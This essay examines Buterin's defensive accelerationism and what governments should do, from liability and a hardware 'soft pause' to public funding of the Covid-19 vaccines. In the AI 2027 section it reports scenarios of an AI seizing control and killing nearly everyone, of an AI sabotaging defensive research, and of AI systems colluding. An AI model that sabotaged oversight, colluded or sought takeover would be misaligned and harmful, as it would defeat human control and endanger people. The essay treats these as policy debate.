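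Buterin's own historical example supports the critics' point about delivery. *My techno-optimism* cites the nineteenth-century water engineers who defeated cholera as the inspiration for Balvi's work on air. In London, the engineers worked for a public board that could tax property and dig up streets. Public ownership alone was not enough. Hamburg owned its waterworks but put off filtering the river water, partly because its leaders argued over the cost. Neighboring Altona took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage, and filtered it through sand. When cholera came in 1892, more than 8,000 people died in Hamburg, while Altona suffered far less. Altona's government was local, which suits d/acc, but it was also competent and had paid for filtration before the epidemic.

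### Dangers that no armor can stop

The day after he published his notes, Nielsen added what he called his one major concern. He thinks humanity usually survives dangerous technologies through a "governance feedback loop", in which the response grows with the threat. The ozone treaties are an example, and he sees d/acc as a way to strengthen the loop. But the loop works only if people have time to respond. Londoners breathed smog for generations before the air improved, and the hole in the ozone layer opened years before the gases that caused it disappeared from shops. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be easy for anyone to make once the method was known. He thinks the only sensible protection would be for nobody to learn the recipe.

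Nielsen takes the idea of a vulnerable world from Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists did not know this in advance.

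He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization if they could. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

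Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would fail. If one person in a million would use a homemade nuclear weapon, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 such people, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still leave 80 explosions. He concludes that stability might require extremely effective preventive policing in every country and a world authority strong enough to make every country do it. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears and that constantly sends video and sound to computers that check for suspicious behavior. An official reviews any recording they flag.

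Bostrom does not recommend building this system today. He warns that even a well-meant version would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on. Buterin quotes the freedom-tag scenario in his 2025 essay as an extreme example of centralized control, and objects that the people in charge may themselves be the danger. The same calculation supports his objection, because if 99% success is too little, the watchers must be nearly perfect, and none of them can be like the 8,000 people they are watching for. Freedom tags could lead to tyranny and still fail to prevent an explosion.

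This objection to Bostrom's remedy still leaves his problem unsolved. Air filters and vaccines can make a virus less dangerous, but no comparable defense would protect a city from a homemade nuclear weapon. If technologies of that sort are possible, d/acc needs some way to keep people from discovering or using them. Nobody has discovered one so far, but that is weak evidence that none are possible.

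Nielsen's preference for ignorance leaves more room for voluntary action than Bostrom's does. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments on recombinant DNA, in which researchers combine genes from different organisms. Their colleagues complied, and scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. But the group was small, its members knew one another, and most depended on public grants. The US government soon made the rules a condition of its funding. A voluntary pause would be much harder to achieve if thousands of companies expected large profits from the technology.

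### Investor, provider or referee

People who agree that defense needs a capable government disagree about what that government should do. The economist Mariana Mazzucato wants it to invest. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argues that governments often take the largest risks early in a technology's development, before private investors can see a profit. American public agencies paid for much of the early research behind the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens, which Apple later combined in the iPhone. She thinks the public should share in the profits when such investments succeed, so that governments can cover their losses on the failures and fund new investments.

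Mazzucato writes about innovation in general, but Starlink, one of Buterin's favorite defensive technologies, fits her account. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, was nearly out of money in December 2008 when NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Without that contract there would probably be no Starlink. NASA was buying a cargo service it needed, though, not planning a satellite network, and it left the engineering to SpaceX.

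The economist Deirdre McCloskey and the political theorist Alberto Mingardi make a similar point against Mazzucato in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that the agencies she praises usually had military or scientific aims, and that consumers got useful products only because private firms tried many combinations and the market rejected most of them. This is a strong objection to the idea that officials can pick the products of the future, but a weaker one to the case for public investment in defense, where officials need only identify a danger and pay people who can reduce it.

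Callaci and Vaheesan think governments rely too much on this kind of steering. In the 1990s, officials in the Clinton administration wanted a government that would "steer more, row less", which meant setting goals and leaving private contractors to do the work. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 similarly used tax incentives to encourage companies to build clean energy. Callaci and Vaheesan want governments to do more of the work themselves. Their best example is the health service of the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its patients usually stay with it for life, so it benefits later from money it spends on prevention today. A private insurer has less reason to prevent an illness that may appear after the customer has moved to a competitor.

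That reasoning applies well to defense against rare disasters, where the benefits may also arrive decades after the spending. But the department's record is mixed. In 2014 investigators found that staff at its Phoenix hospital had kept unofficial waiting lists to hide how long veterans waited for care, and the secretary of veterans affairs resigned. The department's greatest success also looks partly decentralized. Callaci and Vaheesan themselves report that career staff who worked with patients developed its pioneering electronic records, often against directives from Washington. Defensive accelerationists could reply that the local staff deserve the credit and that Washington hindered them.

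Callaci and Vaheesan would accept much of this reply. They argue that public participation makes governments more capable in the long run, because officials learn what is going wrong and citizens are more willing to cooperate. In the 1930s, the Department of Agriculture brought together social scientists and hundreds of thousands of rural people to draw up plans for their own districts. They also describe how public programs can strengthen private interests. The department's farm policy made a conservative farmers' lobby more powerful, and the lobby later helped weaken New Deal reforms. Callaci and Vaheesan fear that policies to promote data centers could similarly strengthen large technology companies. This is very close to Buterin's worry about governments and companies that protect each other.

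Participation takes time, however, and a government responding to an epidemic has only weeks. Callaci and Vaheesan praise the Federal Trade Commission for inviting public comments on its plan to ban noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival firm. The agency received about 26,000 comments and improved the rule. But the final rule came in 2024, five years after the petition that asked for a ban, and a judge in Texas then blocked it.

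The abundance liberals blame such delays on the safeguards themselves. According to Jacobin's *Abundance for the 99 Percent* (2025), Klein and Thompson's book *Abundance* also makes a case for industrial policy, a form of economic planning. In *Why Nothing Works*, Marc Dunkelman also criticizes the safeguards. As American Affairs explains, he thinks American progressives have always wanted two conflicting things: a central government strong enough to intervene and protection against abuse of its power. He thinks fear of abuse has dominated since the 1960s, and that the resulting rules prevent governments from delivering the public goods progressives want.

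Dunkelman doesn't discuss d/acc, but his argument is a warning for it. Each check on central power may be sensible, yet enough of them can leave a government unable to build a sewer. Callaci and Vaheesan dispute the evidence. They cite a 2014 estimate that 95% of federal actions covered by the main environmental review law were exempt from detailed study, and that only 1% needed a full environmental impact statement. These percentages count actions regardless of size. If the 1% includes most of the large dams, railways and power lines, the law could still delay the most important projects, even though it rarely requires a full statement.

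The economist Tyler Cowen's position is closer to Buterin's own politics. In a January 2020 blog post, he described "state capacity libertarianism", which combines enthusiasm for markets with the belief that markets need a strong state. He distinguishes a strong state from a large or tyrannical one. In his view, many of America's failures come from too much regulation, but others come from a government that can't fix congested roads, improve schools or deal with climate change. He expects people who share his view to favor infrastructure, public support for science and nuclear power. Cowen's position would let a defensive accelerationist ask for a better health agency without wanting a bigger government overall.

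Cowen and others point out that rich countries usually have capable states. The economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter doubt that state capacity made these countries rich. They suggest that wealthy societies without strong states may have been conquered by neighbors that had them, leaving historians to observe only the rich societies that had strong states. If they are right, state capacity contributes less to prosperity than Cowen thinks but is still essential to defense.

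A strong state is hard to keep limited, and d/acc's main reply to all these writers is that officials can later use capacity built for defense to control people. That danger is much smaller when a government promises to buy 100 million doses of a vaccine than when it orders people to stay at home and checks whether they do. The critics' case is therefore strongest for government funding and weaker for surveillance and compulsion.

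### Governments that accelerate defense themselves

Some writers want governments to adopt the defensive half of d/acc as official policy. *My techno-optimism* recommends a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford as a good explanation of differential technology development. They argue that governments and other funders should consider how technologies affect one another's risks. They distinguish safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less likely to cause harm (such as a better containment system for a virus laboratory); defensive technologies, which protect people from the harm (such as a vaccine); and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk (such as a research method that needs no live virus).

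Sandbrink and colleagues want this analysis to guide public research budgets and regulation, as well as decisions by philanthropists and companies. Their proposal centers on timing. If a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and its defense in fifteen, society will be exposed for five years. A funder could close the gap by speeding up the defense by five years, or by speeding it up by three and delaying the danger by two. Volunteers can help speed up the defense, but delaying the danger usually requires the cooperation of governments, because a developer who stops alone loses the race to one who doesn't.

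The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, turned similar ideas into specific projects in *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for using AI to speed up science and strengthen security. The proposals are addressed largely to the American government and to philanthropists. One would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of widely used but vulnerable software in a programming language that prevents many common security errors. The code is free for anyone to use, so no single company has enough reason to pay for all the work. This is another example of Hirshleifer's best-shot problem, and the proposed solution is a funder large enough to pay for the whole project.

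In Britain, the same people have promoted defensive acceleration in business and in government. Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology firms. In 2024 it opened a program, def/acc, inspired by Buterin's essay. According to 80,000 Hours, Entrepreneur First paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for cofounders and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. Clifford had helped lead the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. He was also the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, and later wrote a national plan for AI that the government adopted.

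Def/acc is a private program, and its investors expect a return. By Nielsen's reasoning, it will favor defenses that customers will pay for, such as security software for banks, over clean air in poor schools. ARIA doesn't need to make a profit, so it can support work that has no obvious customer. For example, it has committed £59 million to research on AI systems that engineers could mathematically prove to be safe.

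The name "def/acc" also leaves out the decentralization and democracy that Buterin includes in the "d". In his 2025 essay he criticizes people who want to accelerate defense but don't care who controls it. He regards closed research and resistance to public scrutiny as mild forms of centralized control that are easy to overlook. ARIA gives him some reason for concern. Parliament exempted the new agency from Britain's Freedom of Information Act so that staff could work quickly without answering requests from the public, but the exemption also made the agency less accountable.

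Defense programs can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

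Nielsen adds that officials and outsiders may disagree about what counts as defense, since many countries with nuclear weapons have described those weapons as defensive. A government can reduce these dangers by choosing what it accelerates. An insider could start an epidemic by stealing from a collection of live pathogens, a risk that better masks and air filters don't carry. The government could also require, as Balvi does, that the projects it funds be open source. Independent scientists could then check a publicly funded vaccine, and other countries could make it without asking permission.

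## What role for government Buterin's later writings accept

Buterin's 2023 essay left open what governments should do about dangerous AI. In January 2025, he admitted that he had offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad" beyond vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. Over the next two years he proposed lawsuits, a treaty on computer hardware, and laws to make companies share their technology. He wrote much less about governments funding or supplying defenses.

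### Making people pay for damage

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that d/acc might succeed if the world had 50 years to prepare, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. They thought builders couldn't finish enough defenses in that time, so governments would also have to restrain AI developers. Buterin didn't endorse those dates, but he asked which regulations he would support if AI were very risky and might arrive within about five years.

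Buterin began with liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue whoever was responsible. Liability goes out of date less easily than a rule about training costs. Legislators don't have to predict which models will be dangerous, because judges can apply the same principle to technology that didn't exist when the law passed.

Buterin would rather put liability on users than on anyone else, because they decide what an AI does. A user who may have to pay for the damage will prefer a tool that keeps checking what she wants over an agent that pursues its own goals. He also expects user liability to have fewer side effects, since companies that fear lawsuits might keep their models secret, check every customer's identity or refuse to serve whole regions of the world.

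Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so Buterin would also allow claims against deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service, and against the developers who built it. He describes this as a "tax" on control. People could build things they don't control, but those who keep control would have to use some of that control to prevent harm. He would even consider allowing claims against the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking it, in the course of causing a catastrophe. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its DNA-printing machine before anyone attacked it.

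Liability works badly when the damage exceeds the defendant's wealth. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and removes a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The test is worth running because it prevents $10 million in expected damage. But a company with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 and it saves money by skipping the test. Richer defendants narrow this gap, which is why Buterin considers holding parties other than users liable. American law handles the same problem in nuclear power by making operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, though this wouldn't help if a disaster left nobody to sue.

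For smaller disasters, an American case supports Buterin's hope that lawsuits can spread defensive technology. In March 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a reliable radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings that had sent other tugs into harbor. No law required a radio, and many tugs did without one. A federal appeals court held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The court set a safety standard without a regulator, but it did so four years after the storm, and the warnings came from the federal Weather Bureau, which gave them to everyone free.

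Making the owners of hijacked equipment liable could also hurt victims of the attack. If an AI took over a hospital's computers, paying damages would leave the hospital less money for new machines. A court could excuse hospitals that had taken reasonable care, but someone would first have to define reasonable care. Judges often rely on standards that engineers or public agencies have already written.

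### A lock on AI hardware

Buterin said he would go further than liability if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular." He proposed a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks one year in which people treated the danger like a war could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

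A simple version would make owners register their AI hardware and prove where it is. Buterin also describes a more advanced version, in which manufacturers would build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them free of military ties, each published a digital signature every week. The signatures wouldn't be tied to particular machines, so the bodies couldn't exempt one company or army from a shutdown.

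He gives several reasons for this design. Computing power has mattered a great deal through every recent generation of AI, so a limit on it should outlast a limit on training budgets. The lock would burden developers little until someone used it. People would resist any attempt to extend it to laptops, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance. Buterin also prefers the lock to export controls, which assume that one's own side is trustworthy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks limiting everyone equally is safer.

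Both proposals need working states. Liability needs courts that can follow technical evidence and collect damages, sometimes from a company abroad. The soft pause needs governments to agree on a treaty, control what leaves the chip factories, and send inspectors into data centers, including military ones. Controlling the factories is the easiest of these tasks, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspecting military sites is the hardest. An army that removed the lock from its own hardware would gain an enormous advantage during a pause, and only an inspector with access to its sites could detect this.

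The lock would also take years to become useful. Old hardware wouldn't have it, and a 90% cut requires at least 90% of the world's industrial AI computing power to have it. If the total doubled every year and no hardware wore out, half the total would have the lock a year after the rule took effect, and three-quarters after two years. Reaching 90% would take more than three years, and 99% more than six and a half. In the five-year scenario that Buterin set out to address, governments would therefore have to act almost immediately. They could order owners to switch off older machines, but he distrusts legal orders because an army can get an exemption.

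Buterin had warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people would try to seize any institution able to halt AI. The lock makes such a seizure less attractive, since a government that captured one of the three bodies could halt everyone's AI but couldn't exempt its own. But a country with few data centers would lose little from a halt, so if it controlled a signature, it could threaten to withhold it unless countries with many made concessions. The bodies would also have to be very reliable. If each independently missed one signature in 100 weeks, the world's industrial AI would stop about three times every two years.

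Buterin calls liability and the soft pause stopgaps. He thinks anything a supercomputer can do today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years, and neither measure would then be enough. He sees them as ways to gain time to build defenses.

### A treaty, public AI and local police

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher), the writer Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese developers race, a single AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025), published that July, Buterin accepted most of this story for the sake of argument, but objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses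 stay roughly where they were.

Buterin's alternative included cleaner air and instant tests for infection, which he estimated could together stop known airborne diseases from spreading. It also included software that AI checks for bugs before release and personal AIs that warn their owners about manipulation. He didn't promise that humanity would win outright, but he thought an AI that already had a lot of power and a lot to lose might be deterred if its attack would probably fail in part.

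Buterin now thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. In January he had supported a hardware pause only if liability proved too weak, but he no longer attached that condition. He expected people close to the military to push hard for an exemption and wrote that "this must not be allowed", because AI progress by militaries alone could be more dangerous than no treaty. He also supported transparency rules for AI laboratories and was glad that the US Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

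The same essay contains his clearest support for public provision. He wrote that initiatives like Public AI, a movement for AI that the public can use and hold to account, were increasingly a good idea, and that they would spread AI's abilities widely and give the people who run essential infrastructure the tools to act quickly. He gave the subject one sentence and didn't discuss who should pay. Two months later, two public universities and the national supercomputing center in Switzerland released an example of such AI. Apertus was an open model that they had trained on a publicly funded machine. Anyone could inspect how they had built it, but it was well behind the best commercial models. A government would have to spend far more to give its hospitals a nearly equal AI for defending themselves.

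Buterin also wanted local authorities to run physical security. One AI can't take over every police force at once if each city or country runs its own force with technology it controls. He warned that governments "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data systems to armies and police. But a town that chooses its own security software needs staff who can judge whether it works, and small towns struggle to hire such people. A national agency could help by testing products and publishing the results, while leaving the choice to the towns.

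### Who would install the defenses in time

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong the next day with a detailed reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that it was dangerous to build one dominant AI and trust it to be good, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defense. He mainly disagreed about who would build the defenses, and when. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining where the protective AIs came from. He suggested that nobody might be able to build them until 2028, and that by then the leading company's AIs might already be working against anyone who tried.

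Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Kokotajlo accepted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could do this, but he doubted such a company would exist. He expected the leaders to absorb or defeat their competitors, and feared that even a six-month lead would be too large to overcome. A company that took the time to make its AI safe would probably fall more than three months behind.

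The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay matters less if an AI also needs years to roll out the machines for a takeover. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading companies into one project. But slow construction would also delay the defenders. Lamps and filters have to go into millions of existing buildings, and governments have an advantage because they own many schools and hospitals and can change the building code for the rest. In discussing companies and AIs, neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson considered whether a government could start installing the equipment before anyone had built a superintelligence.

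Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years, doubted that anyone would start early. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research or invest heavily in defenses. In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended such funding elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began, and restricting research does not provide defenses such as air filters in buildings.

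Another commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare for a biological attack on their own, even with cheaper equipment. Buterin partly accepted this, writing that collective measures would be needed to save more than "a small community of hobbyists". Viliam's figure is a guess, but people usually buy little protection against rare disasters. In the United States, for example, most homeowners don't have flood insurance unless a mortgage lender requires it.

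Some of the commenters discussed whether anyone would notice an AI that sabotaged defensive research. Kokotajlo imagined a leading company that loudly funded many d/acc projects, except for the few that could stop its own AI. Davidson suggested that the company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat any good idea the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo didn't think the company's employees could agree on what the differences between the lists meant. He compared them to the public, which wasn't forcing OpenAI to adopt the reforms independent experts would rank highest. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, answered that a few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but that most of civil society together with the US government would have a large one. He thought the leading company's employees had that stronger influence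 over their own AIs, so comparing the lists could work if all of them took defense seriously. Kokotajlo conceded this, but he had expected the company's leaders to trust their AI.

Kokotajlo raised a further problem for local security. Even if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still face an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies, both under Consensus-1's control. Finnveden similarly doubted that America's police forces could together resist its national military. He suggested having different AI systems run different military units, but worried that the systems might collude. If he is right, the most important decentralization would happen inside a national institution rather than through local police.

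Kokotajlo's remedy was close to Buterin's treaty. He wanted international coordination to govern the development of advanced AI, with about as much central power as the United Nations Security Council. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected that a binding AI treaty was unlikely because each of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. This is too pessimistic about treaties in general. Governments don't need the council's approval to sign one, and they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 outside it. The veto matters more when a country breaks a treaty and the others want the council to punish it. Buterin's lock would reverse the effect of a veto, because a body that refused to sign would stop the computing. But China and the United States would have to accept the lock first.

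### Making companies share their technology

In his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", Buterin worries less about catastrophe than about companies and governments that grow too large for anyone to resist. Knowledge used to spread as workers changed jobs and competitors copied products. He thinks this happens less when a company can sell a device or an online service and keep control of how it works. He therefore wants governments to force technology to spread through common standards, limits on noncompete clauses, and taxes on proprietary products.

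These policies vary greatly in how strong a regulator they need. California has refused to enforce most noncompete clauses since 1872, which required almost no new bureaucracy. A company needs a court to stop an engineer from joining a rival, so the state can free the engineer by refusing to enforce the clause. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helps explain why Silicon Valley grew faster than the technology district around Boston, where courts enforced such clauses.

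Standards take more work. In 2009 the European Commission persuaded the main phone makers to adopt a common charger voluntarily. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector and offered an adapter. In 2022 the European Union passed a law that required new phones to use USB-C from the end of 2024. The law succeeded where the voluntary agreement had stalled, but officials had to choose a technical standard, and they will have to revise it when engineers invent a better connector.

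The tax would need the strongest regulator, because somebody would have to measure how proprietary each product is. Buterin suggests that the charge could depend on this and fall to zero for a company that shares its technology. Suppose that the top rate is 10% and a company sells ten million phones a year at $800 each. If an assessor decides that the phone is 60% proprietary, the company owes $480 million. Persuading the assessor that the figure is 30% would save it $240 million a year, so it can afford a large team of lawyers and engineers to argue its case. It might also try to lower the figure by publishing thousands of pages of code that nobody can use. Secrecy has no standard unit, and Europe's carbon tariff, which resembles the proposed tax, is hard to run even though a ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere.

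Buterin could reply that a simple tax is better than a precise one. A law might exempt any product whose full design is available under an open license and tax everything else at the same rate. That would leave less to argue about, but it would give a company no reward for sharing only part of its technology. Either way, forced sharing requires officials who can resist the largest companies in the world, the same companies Buterin fears will capture the government.

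### The disputes of 2026

In March 2026 Buterin broke with the Future of Life Institute over its political advocacy. He had been one of the largest donors to the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In 2023 it organized an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

A person can support a treaty and still dislike the campaign for it, so the break didn't contradict what Buterin had written about hardware. But it left him without an obvious way to get the treaty. Governments rarely accept limits on their own militaries without organized pressure. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines followed years of work by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nonprofits that won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. Most countries joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. The campaign relied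 on the kind of coordinated political action that Buterin distrusts on AI.

In October, Buterin backed Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced hacking skills out of a model's training. This was a company's choice, not a law, but his distinction between restricting uses and restricting users would still be a useful guide for legislators. Restricting users requires a register of people and a check on everyone who logs in, while restricting uses requires officials who can test what a model can do, which gives them much less information about private citizens.

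In November, Buterin was still warning that a few people might end up dominating everyone else in the name of AI safety. On 28 November he published *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026), a reply to Scott Alexander. Under SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", someone who thinks her AI company is recklessly building a world-ending technology should leave at once and explain her concerns to the media and to governments. Alexander opposed it because he wanted to leave room for Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race for the lead.

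In Buterin's own summary of Plan C, only the safety-minded companies pause, although EconoTimes described the plan as including a push for a worldwide halt. These companies first widen their lead as much as possible. When their AI is about to become dangerous, they stop and work on making it safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. Governments have no part in this version, and nobody outside the companies decides whether the AI is ready.

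Buterin found little practical difference between Plan C and a cruder call for America to dominate AI, because both would have the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side. He judged the plan by a version of the Golden Rule, which he says he learned partly from Alexander's writing. Under this rule, people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argued that if every company that trusted itself followed Plan C, they would all be racing one another. He said he had only medium confidence in his argument.

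The two men may agree more about governments than about companies. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Mowshowitz, who sides with SURA, thinks the practical differences are smaller than they seem. Governments would have to enforce a global pause, much as they would Buterin's hardware treaty. The disagreement is mainly about what employees should do while no such agreement exists.

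Buterin also suggested a "transparent sandbox" for powerful models. According to EconoTimes, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be physically divided between jurisdictions so that no single organization held them all. If three countries each kept a third, none could copy or run the whole model without the other two. Like the three signatures of the soft pause, this arrangement depends on states. Each country would need to guard its share against thieves and spies, and have courts strong enough to stop its own government from seizing it.

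### Rules and provision

| Date | What governments would do | What Buterin rejects |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Let victims sue; gain the ability to halt most industrial AI computing | Locks on consumer devices; limits on one side only |
| July 2025 | Agree on a hardware treaty; make laboratories more transparent; support public AI; keep policing local | Military exemptions; one dominant AI; universal surveillance |
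| December 2025 | Set standards; limit noncompete clauses; tax proprietary products | Government as a player with aims of its own |
| March 2026 | Nothing new | The Future of Life Institute's political advocacy |
| October 2026 | At most, restrict dangerous uses | Restrictions based on who the user is |
| November 2026 | Listen to employees who quit; help to keep a model's weights divided | Control by a small group that trusts itself |

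Buterin's proposals of January 2025 are a real concession, because he accepted that his critics had found a gap and filled it with measures that only governments could enforce. He had already told libertarians in 2023 that d/acc could accept some government intervention, but a device that could stop nearly all of the world's industrial AI goes far beyond that. The July treaty extends the concession. "Balance of power" concedes little, because it uses the state for Buterin's original purpose of breaking up concentrated power. His statements in 2026 mostly clarify whom he distrusts, and none of them withdraws the treaty or the liability rules.

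Buterin has conceded much less about government as a provider. In January 2025 he preferred decentralized mechanisms for funding public goods. That July he expected an AI to install the sensors and filters, and he supported public AI without saying which public body should build it. His largest request for government funding is still the $5 billion for pandemic defenses that he mentioned to 80,000 Hours in 2024.

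This pattern is strange if the aim is to avoid dangerous powers. An official who orders air filters for schools can waste money or favor a friend's company, but she can't shut down the world's data centers. One explanation is that Buterin objects most to discretion. A lock that stops everyone, a standard connector and a right to sue all treat everyone alike. A purchasing office has to choose between suppliers and decide which schools come first, which makes it a player in Buterin's sense even when its staff are honest.

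Published criteria and open bidding can limit that discretion, and a government could buy open-source designs that any manufacturer may produce. None of this would conflict with the rules Buterin already accepts. Without some such arrangement, his plan is incomplete. The soft pause is supposed to give people one or two years to build defenses, but he doesn't say in the January or July essay who would order, pay for and install them before the computers started again.

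## Covid-19 vaccines: what governments supplied and what they did not

The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a defense can be developed when governments order and pay for it in an emergency. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a vaccine against it on 11 December. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years.

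Defensive accelerationists can credit private companies, which developed and manufactured most of the doses. Their critics can reply that governments had paid for much of the science and had promised to buy the vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. To judge between these views, it helps to ask which of these contributions were necessary.

### Research before 2020

The first two Covid-19 vaccines the FDA authorized, from Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna, used messenger RNA (mRNA). This molecule carries instructions that the body's cells follow to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognize. Scientists can design such a vaccine from a genetic sequence alone. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on their design within days of seeing the virus's sequence.

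Vaccine developers could work so quickly because other researchers had already solved several hard problems. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced the public money behind four inventions: the tiny bubbles of fat that carry mRNA into cells, the chemical changes that stop the immune system from attacking it, the exact shape of the virus's spike protein, and the methods for turning mRNA into a vaccine for people. They found that the US government spent $337 million directly on this work between 1985 and 2019. The NIH supplied $116 million and the Department of Defense $72 million. The remaining $148 million came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that funds defenses against epidemics and biological attack, and went to Moderna for a Zika vaccine.

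Lalani and colleagues' figure is probably low, because it leaves out $5.9 billion in NIH grants that were only indirectly related to the vaccines, as well as spending by other countries. Canada had funded much of the work on the fat bubbles that carry the mRNA, and Germany had supported BioNTech's founders since the late 1990s.

Private investors also took large risks, putting more than $2 billion into Moderna before the pandemic, although it had never brought a product to market. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compared Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine as quickly. It concluded that the two successful companies had benefited from years of their own research and trials against other diseases, as well as from government support.

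Public funders also missed one of the best ideas. Katalin Karikó, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for showing how to modify mRNA, spent years at the University of Pennsylvania failing to win grants for it. The university demoted her in 1995, and she joined BioNTech in 2013. Her experience supports the defensive accelerationists' view that no single committee should decide which ideas get funded. But her collaborator Drew Weissman did have NIH money, and it isn't clear that a private investor would have paid for their laboratory in the 1990s, when a product was decades away.

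### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Officials chose six vaccine candidates that used three different technologies, so that a flaw in one technology wouldn't make the program fail.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the program saved time. Companies overlapped or combined the phases of their clinical trials, and ran some animal studies at the same time as the human trials. They still tested each vaccine on a small number of people before giving it to thousands. The largest change was that companies started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, when they would normally wait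 for good results. They would have had to throw the doses away if the vaccine had failed.

The US government took a financial risk by committing money to Covid-19 vaccines before the FDA had authorized any. GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) valued the federal awards made between March and November 2020 at $12.8 billion, for development and an initial 600 million doses. By mid-March 2021, the government had committed at least $20 billion.

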